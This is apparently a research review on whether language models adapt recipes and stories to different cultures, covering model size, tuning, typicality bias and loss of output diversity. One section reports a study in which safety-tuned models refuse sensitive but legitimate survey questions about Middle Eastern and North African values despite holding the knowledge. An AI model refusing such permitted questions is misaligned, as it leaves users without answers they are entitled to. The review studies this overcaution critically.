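*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared 54 pieces written by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with texts from the traditions they were written in. The references were 42 passages in English translation from the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folktales. On average, the pieces were closer to the passages from their own tradition (cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space) than to those from the other two (0.41 to 0.56). This is evidence against the idea that a model writes the same Indian story for all three traditions, though names like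 "Pabuji", which appear in both the prompts and the references, may account for some of the similarity.

Rathore also found that each model's average pieces for different traditions were fairly similar, at 0.52 to 0.66, and calls this partial homogenisation. Homogenisation means a loss of variety, so it needs a starting point, but the study gives no matching figure for the human traditions. Averages of many texts also tend to look more alike than single texts do, because averaging removes what is particular to each. Without the human figure, 0.66 could be too high or about right. (TALES, a larger study of stories about India, relied on human annotators instead of embeddings.)

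D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, provide a better baseline for variety, although not for culture. They had ten models write stories from 44 prompts on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from each other's ideas. They then compared stories three at a time, judging which of two candidates had a narrative more similar to the reference story's. An automatic method made most of these judgments and agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

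When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, it was usually the closer match, and for most of the larger models this happened 80 to 90% of the time. When a person had written the reference, a candidate by another person was the closer match only 30.8% of the time, so human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to one another. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets one model writing twice against two different people. But stories by different models also resembled each other. In a smaller test, human judges chose a second model's story over a human story as the closer match to a model's reference in 91% of judgments.

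The nationality of the human writers in that study wasn't recorded, so the study can't show whether people from different countries tell different stories. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, recruited people by language and country, but asked them to interpret stories instead of writing them. Participants read summaries of novels from 14 countries and wrote the moral of each. For example, one reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that people who have plenty should share. Every summary was available in all 14 languages through machine translation, and three people wrote a moral for each version, giving 588 morals in total.

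The morals people gave differed only slightly by language. Their average similarity was 0.42 across languages and just 0.011 higher within the same language (p = 0.054). The seven models' morals varied even less across languages and concentrated on fewer values. As with recipes, the models failed to reproduce a human pattern that is itself weak. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human answers for looking too much like model output, which could exaggerate the gap between people and models. They report that their results held when they included those answers.

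Models don't always vary too little between cultures. In one respect, GPT-4.1 differed more between English and German than human writers did. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the first sentences of old English and German books and had them continue. It then counted sentences in which the surroundings create a mood, such as a stuffy smell lingering in a room. These made up about 19% of the human openings in both languages, but 47% of GPT-4.1's English openings and 38% of its German ones. None of the human books is later than 1940, so part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the human writers may reflect changes in literary fashion.

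### How recipes can differ too much and stories too little

The recipe and story results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Carichon and colleagues found that models' recipes differ from the original dish more than human adaptations do, while Bhatt's group and Rettberg and Wigers found that models' stories for different countries hardly differ from one another. A model that swaps surface markers and keeps a generic core would produce both results.

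Suppose a human cook and a model each adapt Moroccan couscous for Spain, which is close to Morocco, and for Jamaica, which is far away. If each recipe consists of five equally common words, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two recipes, with equal weights, is the share of each recipe's words that don't appear in the other.

| Recipe | Words | Divergence from the Moroccan recipe |
|---|---|---|
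| Moroccan reference | couscous, carrot, chickpeas, lamb, cumin | 0 |
| Human, Spain | couscous, carrot, chickpeas, lamb, paprika | 0.2 |
| Human, Jamaica | couscous, carrot, chickpeas, pineapple, jerk | 0.4 |
| Model, Spain | couscous, onion, garlic, salt, paprika | 0.8 |
| Model, Jamaica | couscous, onion, garlic, salt, jerk | 0.8 |

The model's recipes are much further from the Moroccan one than the human cook's, but they are closer to each other. The model's two versions differ in a single word, so their divergence is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the human cook's. As in premise 3, the human cook's novelty rises with distance, from 0.2 to 0.4, while the model's stays at 0.8 because it replaces the Moroccan core with the same generic one for every target country.

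Real Moroccan recipes also contain onion and salt, so the generic core may consist more of the model's usual way of writing instructions than of ingredients. The explanation works either way, but it remains a hypothesis. Carichon and colleagues didn't compare the models' Jamaican and Spanish versions with each other, and the honesty stories have no original to measure distance from. The recipe data could settle the question for food, because they contain both human and model versions of the same dish for many countries.

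The explanation also predicts that a model's versions for different countries should be more alike than the human versions, even after accounting for one model having written them all. If they were just as varied, the excess divergence would need another cause, such as the repetition penalty.

### Children's stories and one-line prompts

One objection to the story studies is that their prompts invite templates. Children's stories about honesty tend to be simple and end well in any country, and human authors also write "there lived a young boy named". Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the genre may matter. Their prompt also asks for a story *for* an Indian child, and an author in Mumbai might respond with a tale about a dragon rather than a distinctively Indian story.

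Similar prompts also make stories similar. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Payam (2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were about 41% closer to each other than stories from different prompts on similar subjects. Bhatt's prompts on a given topic differ only in the nationality, so we should expect the resulting stories to overlap a lot.

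*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier claim that language models are converging on the same ideas. That claim relied partly on pairs of answers with a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed this threshold even when the answers expressed different ideas. But the original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't fully explain their similarity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river.

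The Reddit comparison is the best evidence against the objection, because people wrote more varied stories than the models did from the same prompts. Rettberg and Wigers also found a common plot without asking for children's stories, though they used a one-line prompt and wonder whether it caused the similarity.

More detailed prompts might help. Schaeffer's group found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. But when D K and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, the new stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones. Neither group tested whether a better prompt makes stories differ between countries in the way human stories do. The language of the stories may also matter. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a collection of about 350,000 model-written children's stories in eight languages, shows that patterns in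 English often don't carry over to other languages.

Human storytelling has templates too. In 1928 the folklorist Vladimir Propp reduced about 100 Russian folktales to 31 recurring plot elements, such as a ban, a departure and a return. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapted his list to 100 popular Chinese web novels and ended up with 34 elements, 15 of them new or revised. It added memory loss, for example, and widened Propp's magical helper to include the "golden finger", a special power or advantage that the hero receives. Using a template is therefore not a failure in itself. A model could write formulaic stories and still localise them holistically if it used a Chinese formula for Chinese readers and a Russian one for Russian readers.

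Researchers could measure how far models fall short of that by giving writers in several countries the same one-line prompt and masking their stories in the same way. GPT-4o Mini's 11% would look normal if the classifier failed after masking 10% of the human vocabulary, but if it took 40%, there would be a much stronger case that the model adapts a template to each country.

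## Whether larger and newer models do better

The first claim in Premise 4 is that making models bigger does not bring their adaptations closer to the human pattern. This would be surprising, because there is a good argument that bigger models should do better.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a steep power law in what the web covers, in which a few things appear constantly and most appear rarely. Suppose that the r-th most common fact about food appears C/r times in the training text, and that a model retains a fact only if it appears at least t times. The model then retains the C/t most common facts. A larger model that needs half as many repetitions retains twice as many facts, and every extra fact is rarer than any the smaller model retained. Facts about little-documented cuisines are the kind it would gain.

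Real models have no such sharp threshold, but their memory grows fairly predictably with size. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) predicted how well models would answer factual questions from memory, using only how often a fact occurs in the training text, how specific it is, and how large the model is. For models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, the prediction accounted for more than 84% of the variation in accuracy.

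If models fall back on onion, garlic and salt because they lack knowledge of the target cuisine, larger models should do so less, especially for countries that English-language websites rarely cover. In the recipe study, however, the model's couscous had plenty of Jamaican ingredients but lacked Moroccan ones. Moroccan food is well documented in English, so more knowledge may not fix that problem.

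### What the recipe study shows about size

Carichon and colleagues report that Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, follows cultural distance no better than smaller models do. They attribute the differences between models mainly to how well each one follows instructions. But four of the six models that wrote usable recipes have between 27 and 32 billion parameters, so the size comparison depends on one larger model (Llama 3) and one smaller one (Phi-4). With only six models, the correlation between size and a score would have to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance, so only a very regular effect would show up.

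The parameter counts aren't quite comparable either. Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3 uses all 70 billion. Llama 3 is also older than Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and the researchers class it as English-only, so its age or training data could have cancelled out a benefit from its size.

The study is slightly better for comparing generations, because Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both have 27 billion parameters. Carichon and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in the newer model. But Gemma 3's scores for difference are much closer to the maximum than Gemma 2's, so this measure could miss an improvement.

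The study therefore found no benefit from size, but it couldn't isolate its effect. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) has the same problem. It compares survey answers from ten models and reports a distinct effect of scale, with larger models generally showing stronger consensus. But its large group includes GPT-4o, while its small group consists of Phi-3 and two Qwen models, so the groups also differ in developer and age.

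### Cultural knowledge usually grows with size

Comparisons within one family of models give clearer results. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) tested whether models could match a short modern scenario to the proverb that fits it. In one Japanese question, a mathematics teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints before handing them out, and the right answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." The scenarios and proverbs were in the language being tested, and the researchers compared the results with those from an existing English proverb test. These are the percentages of correct answers for five sizes of Gemma 3.

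| Parameters | English | Japanese | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 18.4 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| 1 billion | 32.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 billion | 62.4 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 12 billion | 81.3 | 85.0 | 65.3 | 39.2 |
| 27 billion | 83.0 | 86.0 | 70.1 | 41.3 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Larger models clearly do better in Japanese and Arabic, though the gains shrink as the models grow. Haj Ahmed and Grissom call the improvement in Amharic negligible. That is true of Qwen 3, which scored 29.6% with 1.7 billion parameters and 30.7% with 32 billion, but Gemma 3's rise to 41.3% is far too large to be chance on 716 questions. Size seems to help only once a model can read the language reasonably well, and Gemma 3 may be just reaching that point in Amharic.

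A newer model generation can improve scores more than extra parameters do. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) includes scores on questions about monuments in nine countries. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters within Llama 2 raised the average score by about 5 points. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 13 points higher than the larger Llama 2 model and beat it for every country except the United Kingdom, where they nearly tied. In the Arabic proverb test, Aya Expanse with 8 billion parameters almost matched the older Aya with 35 billion (53.5% against 54.5%). Aya Expanse's developers had also improved its multilingual training, so the newer model differed from the older one in several ways at once.

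Larger models don't always do better. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B detect harmful posts in Arabic and Bengali, using F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic hate speech | 23.2 | 53.3 |
| Arabic offensive language | 38.7 | 76.9 |
| Bengali racism | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Bengali threats | 45.7 | 30.7 |

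Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model does not necessarily improve its cultural awareness. The Bengali result is less reliable than it appears, though, because the test data contain only 48 racist posts and 70 threats, and the two models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. The scores also depend heavily on the instructions. When the researchers added a prompt based on anthropological methods, the 70B model's score for threats fell from 30.7 to 0, while the 8B model's rose slightly.

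They also trained both models on about 1,000 examples generated for each culture. Afterwards the two were almost level in Bengali, with the smaller model averaging 51.5 and the larger 50.7. So little training probably wouldn't have closed the gap if the larger model had lacked the ability. It seems more likely that it had applied the wrong standard for what counts as a threat or as racism. Recognising a threat is also a very different task from adapting a recipe, so the result may not carry over.

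### Knowing a custom and using it

Someone who adapts a dish has to use cultural knowledge without a list of answers to choose from. *CultureForest* (2026) compared how models do with and without such a list, using 5,378 questions on everyday customs in 53 countries and regions. Each question involves three customs (for example, that bargaining is an acceptable way to negotiate in Afghan business meetings). In the easy version, the model picks an answer from a list. In the hard version, it writes its own, and a small model trained for the purpose judges whether the answer respects each custom.

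The strongest models all scored above 90% on the easy version. On the hard version, OpenAI's o3 led with 59.9, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 57.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.4. The researchers call this a substantial decline, but hard scores range from −100 to 100, so 57.1 is equivalent to about 79 on a 0-to-100 scale. The models broke a custom in fewer than 1% of cases. They lost points almost entirely for answers the judge classed as neutral, such as ones that did not address the custom.

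Larger models scored higher on average here too. On the hard version, Qwen3.5 scored 18.1 with 0.8 billion parameters and 49.4 with 27 billion. Across families, size did not predict scores well. Mistral 7B scored 35.0 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 34.3.

The researchers also conclude that larger models don't reduce the inequality between countries, but their scores are more mixed. On the hard version of the test, the gap between the best and worst country fell from 101 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 78 for the 27-billion-parameter one, which is still very large. The gap widened on an intermediate version, but the smallest model got only 7% of those questions right, so its scores couldn't differ much between countries. Models from different developers also tended to do badly on the same countries, so switching to another company's model wouldn't help much.

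To separate knowing a custom from applying it, the researchers checked which customs each model knew. A model got credit only if it judged a statement of the custom true and the opposite statement false. Knowing the relevant customs improved accuracy on the intermediate version for Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters, but made almost no difference for those with 0.8 and 2 billion. Larger models knew more customs and also made better use of what they knew. But GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the top models even though it knew the fewest customs, so a test of knowledge can rank models wrongly for a task that requires applying it.

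### Cuisines have neighbours

A model could know many facts about Jamaican and Moroccan food without encoding how similar the two cuisines are. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines how models represent such similarities. For each of nine domains, including food, religion and currency, the researchers asked eight models the same question about 170 countries. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, explains how they turned the answers into a map of which countries resemble one another.

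One number they read off the map is its effective rank, which counts how many distinct patterns it contains. In its usual form, this is

ER = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of the map that the i-th independent pattern accounts for. If all 170 countries had the same answers, there would be one pattern and the effective rank would be 1. If no two countries had anything in common, it would be 170, and ten equal blocs with nothing in common would give 10. Another number, the spectral gap ratio, is high when countries resemble one another and low when each goes its own way.

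The two numbers together separate domains into four kinds. House numbers are much the same everywhere, while currencies mostly differ between countries. Religion divides the world into a few blocs. Food has many local patterns, but neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes. All eight models put food in the same category as currency.

This could explain the recipe results. If a model treats all cuisines as equally different from one another, its Spanish and Jamaican versions of a Moroccan couscous will differ equally from the original, and novelty won't increase with cultural distance.

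There are two reasons for doubt. First, the human standard came from 80 people in 16 regions who ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They too put national dishes near currency, but this ranking doesn't directly measure whether people see clusters of similar cuisines. Second, in the recipe study, models that got the country wrong often named a neighbour, such as Morocco instead of Tunisia. They would be unlikely to do this so often without information about which cuisines are close.

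Size made little difference. MBZUAI reports that Llama 8B ranked first, ahead of the 70B version, and that Gemma's 2B and 9B versions scored about the same. The researchers think performance levels off at around 2 billion parameters. Newer instruction-tuned models matched the human pattern better than older ones, but the older ones include GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters and treated countries as alike in every domain. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of size and tuning.

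The structural score was somewhat useful for predicting how well models would recommend recipes. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with a simulated user based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had scored well on structure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes, while the Gemma models lagged despite doing well on tests of facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample and ranked the models much as the automatic judge had, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, often just minor variations on one dish.

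### Creative tasks and current models

Evidence about size and creative work is thinner, and most of it ignores culture. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares models with professional writers on uncertainty, which is roughly how hard the next word is to predict. Within the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families, the gap between base models and the writers hardly changed with size. Instruction-tuned models had an additional gap, which was smaller in larger models. Larger models may therefore start out no closer to human writers but lose less variety in tuning.

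*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) offers more support for larger models. Across five sizes of Gemma 3, models with more parameters had internal activity that more closely matched people's brain activity during a creative task (r = 0.90). But this match doesn't measure whether people in a particular culture would find the model's ideas new. The story study did examine culture, but its results for two Llama models didn't clearly show whether larger or newer models do better.

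*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test of divergent thinking, covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which are among the newest models, but it doesn't compare cultures. Published scores on cultural knowledge are mostly for slightly older models and are often close to the maximum. On *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical common sense in over 100 languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.7%, though models did worse in languages with less written material. LLM Stats' leaderboard for the same test lists Gemini 3 Pro at 93.4%.

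No one appears to have published results for a current frontier model on the recipe test. The eight models in that study are all open-weight and well behind today's best, so its negative result may not hold for frontier models. Frontier models have improved on knowledge tests, but that doesn't show they would pass the recipe test.

### How to isolate size

A proper test would use one family of models in several sizes, all trained on the same text, for the same number of tokens, and with the same post-training. Existing families only come close. Gemma is a convenient choice, and Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared its sizes on survey questions in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. But the 27-billion version of Gemma 3 was trained on seven times as much text as the 1-billion version. The sizes should also be evenly spread. In the brain study, four of the six Qwen2.5 models had fewer than 10 billion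 parameters, so the trend depended heavily on the two largest.

Every model would then adapt the same dishes for the same countries with the same decoding settings. The researchers should drop the repetition penalty, keep the instructions the same length, and sample several recipes per prompt. They should also compare each adaptation with the same model's version for the origin country, so that a larger model's writing style doesn't count as cultural novelty. Adapting 500 dishes for 19 countries each with one prompt would take about 9,500 recipes per model, far fewer than Carichon and colleagues generated.

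If the recipes were equivalent to 1,000 independent observations, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two models' correlations would have a standard error of up to about 0.045. Such a test would probably detect an increase from 0 to 0.1, but not one from 0 to 0.03.

Half the prompts could list typical ingredients from both cuisines. If larger models did better only without these lists, their advantage would come from knowing more about food. If they also did better with the lists, they would be better at deciding what to keep and what to change.

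Running the same prompts on closed frontier models would show whether the best current models still fail. It wouldn't isolate the effect of size, because developers rarely disclose how large these models are. The test requires no new training, so researchers could do it first.

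## Whether instruction, safety and reasoning tuning help

Tuning can change how a model adapts a dish in two ways. It teaches the model to do what a prompt asks, so that a request for a Jamaican couscous produces a recipe for one. This should help with cultural adaptation. Tuning may also narrow the range of recipes the model writes, which could hurt. Comparing finished models measures both effects together.

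Carichon and colleagues attribute most of the differences between their models to how well each follows instructions, mainly because Falcon and Orion wrote poor recipes. But the study doesn't include both the base and tuned versions of any model, so it can't show what tuning changed.

Neither Gemma 3 nor Qwen3 showed a meaningful improvement over its predecessor, although the researchers describe both as optimised for safety, instruction-following or reasoning. The predecessors, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, had already gone through instruction and preference tuning, so the result suggests that newer tuning did no better than older tuning. It does not show whether either is better than no tuning.

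The study provides even less evidence about reasoning, because it didn't include a model that writes out its working before answering. The version of Qwen3 it tested (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507) answers directly, and Alibaba released a separate "Thinking" version that works through the problem first. A model that first worked out which parts of a Moroccan couscous to keep might adapt the dish better. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, had the best score on the hard version of CultureForest, so reasoning training doesn't seem to stop a model from applying what it knows about customs.

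### How much culture the tuning data contain

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for the problem in the training data. They had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets, including whether each item had any cultural content. A question about what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt counts as cultural, while "Tell me about Mount Everest" doesn't. These are the results for one widely used dataset from each stage of training.

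| Stage | Dataset | Items labelled | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

In Sahu and colleagues' totals, preference data have a higher share of cultural content than instruction data, although the paper describes a consistent decline and says that preference data contain even less culture. The total is higher largely because mathematics, which has little cultural content, makes up 42% of the instruction items and only 4% of the preference items. Without mathematics, the cultural share is between 18 and 19% in both datasets. In most subject areas, preference data have a lower cultural share than instruction data, including in the humanities and arts, where the shares are 36% and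 49%.

The fall from 65% is also smaller than it looks. The researchers gave the labelling model whole documents for pretraining but only the prompts for the later stages, and a long web page is much more likely to mention something cultural than a one-line request. They also took 100,000 English documents and only 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up about 12% of their pretraining sample. Most models are trained on a mixture with much more English, and the cultural share of that mixture may be different.

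Real conversations between people and AI models are a fairer comparison, because the researchers again labelled only the user's side. About 24% of those conversations had cultural content. Such content was half as common in the instruction data, three quarters as common in the preference data, and almost absent from the reasoning data.

Mathematics explains only part of the shortfall. The cultural share is also lower within the "general" category, which includes recipes, lifestyle blogs and social media. It is 74% in the pretraining data, 28% in the instruction data, 30% in the preference data and 8% in the reasoning data.

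People often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Three annotators labelled 100 prompts in each of several languages, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean. Some of their disagreements were probably about the kind of cultural content, since the seven labels included several kinds. The labelling model agreed with the majority of annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, except in traditional Chinese, where it did much worse (0.11). The gap between 12% and 18% may therefore not mean much, but labelling error is unlikely to explain the near absence of culture from the reasoning data.

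A low share of cultural data doesn't prove that tuning harms a model's cultural abilities. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of what it learned in pretraining it later forgets. A higher share wouldn't necessarily help with adaptation either. Most of the cultural items involve facts or passing references, such as adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees, and nearly 95% of translation requests count as cultural. A model could train on thousands of such items without seeing a good example of how to adapt a dish.

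Developers could choose other data. When a large multilingual community wrote the prompts for an instruction dataset called Aya, 68% of them had cultural content. (Sahu and colleagues also trained models using their cultural labels, with mixed results.)

### Refusals on sensitive questions

Safety tuning might make a model withhold cultural knowledge that it still has. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 26 models, using 864 survey questions about values and covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, such as those on domestic violence and gender equality, and 47 as harmless, such as those on the importance of family. Fully tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

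The OLMo 3 models are especially useful here because their developers published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how accurately the 32-billion-parameter model answered the sensitive questions when the researchers asked it, in English, to respond as a citizen of each country. An accuracy of 1 means the model's answer equals the country's average in the survey, and 0 means it is as far from that average as the scale allows.

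| Stage | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The refusal rate nearly quadruples from instruction tuning onwards, while accuracy rises at first and then barely changes. The base model has a higher refusal rate than the instruction-tuned one, probably because base models often give off-topic replies and any reply without an answer counted as a refusal.

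These accuracy figures could be misleading if the model refused the questions it would have got wrong. But on the questions that every version of the smaller OLMo 3 model answered, accuracy still rose from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after preference tuning.

They also looked at the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers when they refused. Across the sensitive questions, these matched the surveys slightly better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). That fits the idea that the models held back knowledge, but the gap disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

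Among the 17 tuned models whose size is public, size had no clear relationship with extra refusals on sensitive questions (rank correlation 0.169, p = 0.517). ALLaM was trained specially for Arabic but still had the largest increase in refusals on these questions, at 37.6 percentage points. GPT-5 had almost no increase and the highest accuracy on sensitive questions, so extensive tuning doesn't have to cause these refusals.

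The refusal rates for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. When people checked 500 replies that an automatic judge had classed as refusals, they found that 27% contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Correcting for this lowered the average gap across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. For FANAR, a small Arabic model, the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points.

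This study is about values, not creativity, and a model is unlikely to refuse a request for couscous. But the study shows that tuning can change what a model will write without making its answers less accurate. Cultural knowledge may therefore survive tuning even when the tuning data contain little of it.

### Why preference tuning favours typical answers

Preference tuning could narrow a model's output even when the model never refuses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, so that the judgments used in preference tuning favour typical answers over equally good unusual ones. They call this typicality bias and write the score of an answer y to a request x as

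r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference tuning, which measures how typical it is. If α is positive, typical answers get a bonus.

Preference tuning looks for the model with the highest average score, minus β times a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The mathematical solution is to multiply each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting in the score above gives

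π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Suppose that a model's Jamaican couscous comes with jerk chicken 60% of the time, curried goat 30% and saltfish 10%, and that all three versions are equally good. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which rescale to about 89%, 11% and less than 1%. The saltfish version almost disappears although no judge thought it was worse. (These numbers are invented.)

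To test whether α is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that people had rated equally correct. They checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. It usually was, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its advantage in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

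These estimates can't go directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers may also differ in other ways, such as clarity. If the clearer answer is both more probable and more helpful, α partly measures clarity.

The researchers also examined four preference datasets and found that base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, uses judgments from GPT-4, so replacing human judges with a model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. However, this test didn't control for the quality of the answers.

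In the formula, "typical" means typical of the text that the base model learned from, which may differ from what people in a culture find typical. In mostly English text, for example, jerk chicken may be typical of Jamaican food because food writers use it to signal Jamaica, regardless of what families in Kingston eat. To a cook there, the version that tuning suppressed could seem more typical than the one it favoured.

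### Where models lose variety

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and *PRISM* (2026) still describes it as a problem in tuned models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied mode collapse using 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. They found that a model often repeats itself and that different models write very similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that some, but not all, of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

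Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and automatic judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. The study compared individuals, not countries. But if reward models generally do badly when people's tastes differ, they are unlikely to do well when tastes differ by country.

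*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case. Instruction-tuned models asked to choose between options with equal probability returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in the models' raw scores corresponded to odds of over a million to one, so no temperature setting available to users could even out the choice. The researchers trace the problem to post-training.

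Typicality bias can't be the whole cause, because some models lose variety before preference tuning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The "Think" line, which learns to reason at length, lost most of its variety during instruction tuning, while the ordinary "Instruct" line lost most of its variety during preference tuning. Preference tuning restored a little variety to the Think line on three mathematics and coding tasks. The researchers suggest that the effect of instruction tuning depends on how broad the training examples are.

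In both lines, the answers became more alike in meaning, while their wording stayed varied. The novelty measures in the recipe study count words and ignore meaning, so they could easily miss this loss of variety. For example, a model could appear varied by describing the same jerk chicken couscous in many different ways.

How much variety disappears also depends on the tuning method and the data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Its score for variety in meaning was 0.46 after instruction tuning alone. Adding preference tuning lowered the score to 0.21 with the PPO algorithm and 0.24 with DPO, but only to 0.41 with KTO. When the researchers used news summaries for the instruction tuning, the score was 0.30 or 0.31 with every method, so preference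 tuning made practically no difference.

### When tuning leaves more variety

Some studies find that tuned models don't lack variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models can vary too little or too much compared with the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Further training on suitable examples moved them closer to the human level in both cases. Preference tuning does tend to reduce variety, according to the same paper, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that changing the training objective can avoid much of the loss.

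The answer also depends on whether useless outputs count. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measured variety only among outputs that were good enough to use, and found that every kind of post-training increased it. The good outputs were more repetitive after post-training, but there were enough extra ones to make up for it. For example, a base model might write 100 couscous recipes, of which ten are usable and all ten are different. A tuned model might write 90 usable recipes for only 30 different dishes, which is far more repetitive but still gives a cook three times as many dishes to choose from.

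In the recipe study, Falcon's instructions were often too short. An untuned model may write more varied text simply because much of it isn't a recipe.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points in a similar direction. It compares how uncertain a model is about each next token with how much its finished answers differ in meaning. Extra uncertainty had nearly three times as strong an effect on variety in tuned models as in base models (slopes of 2.011 and 0.688 on a log-odds scale). This doesn't mean that tuned models give more varied answers overall, because they are usually less uncertain to begin with, as the comparison with professional writers showed.

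A different prompt can also bring variety back. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also judged these outputs more varied.

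| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

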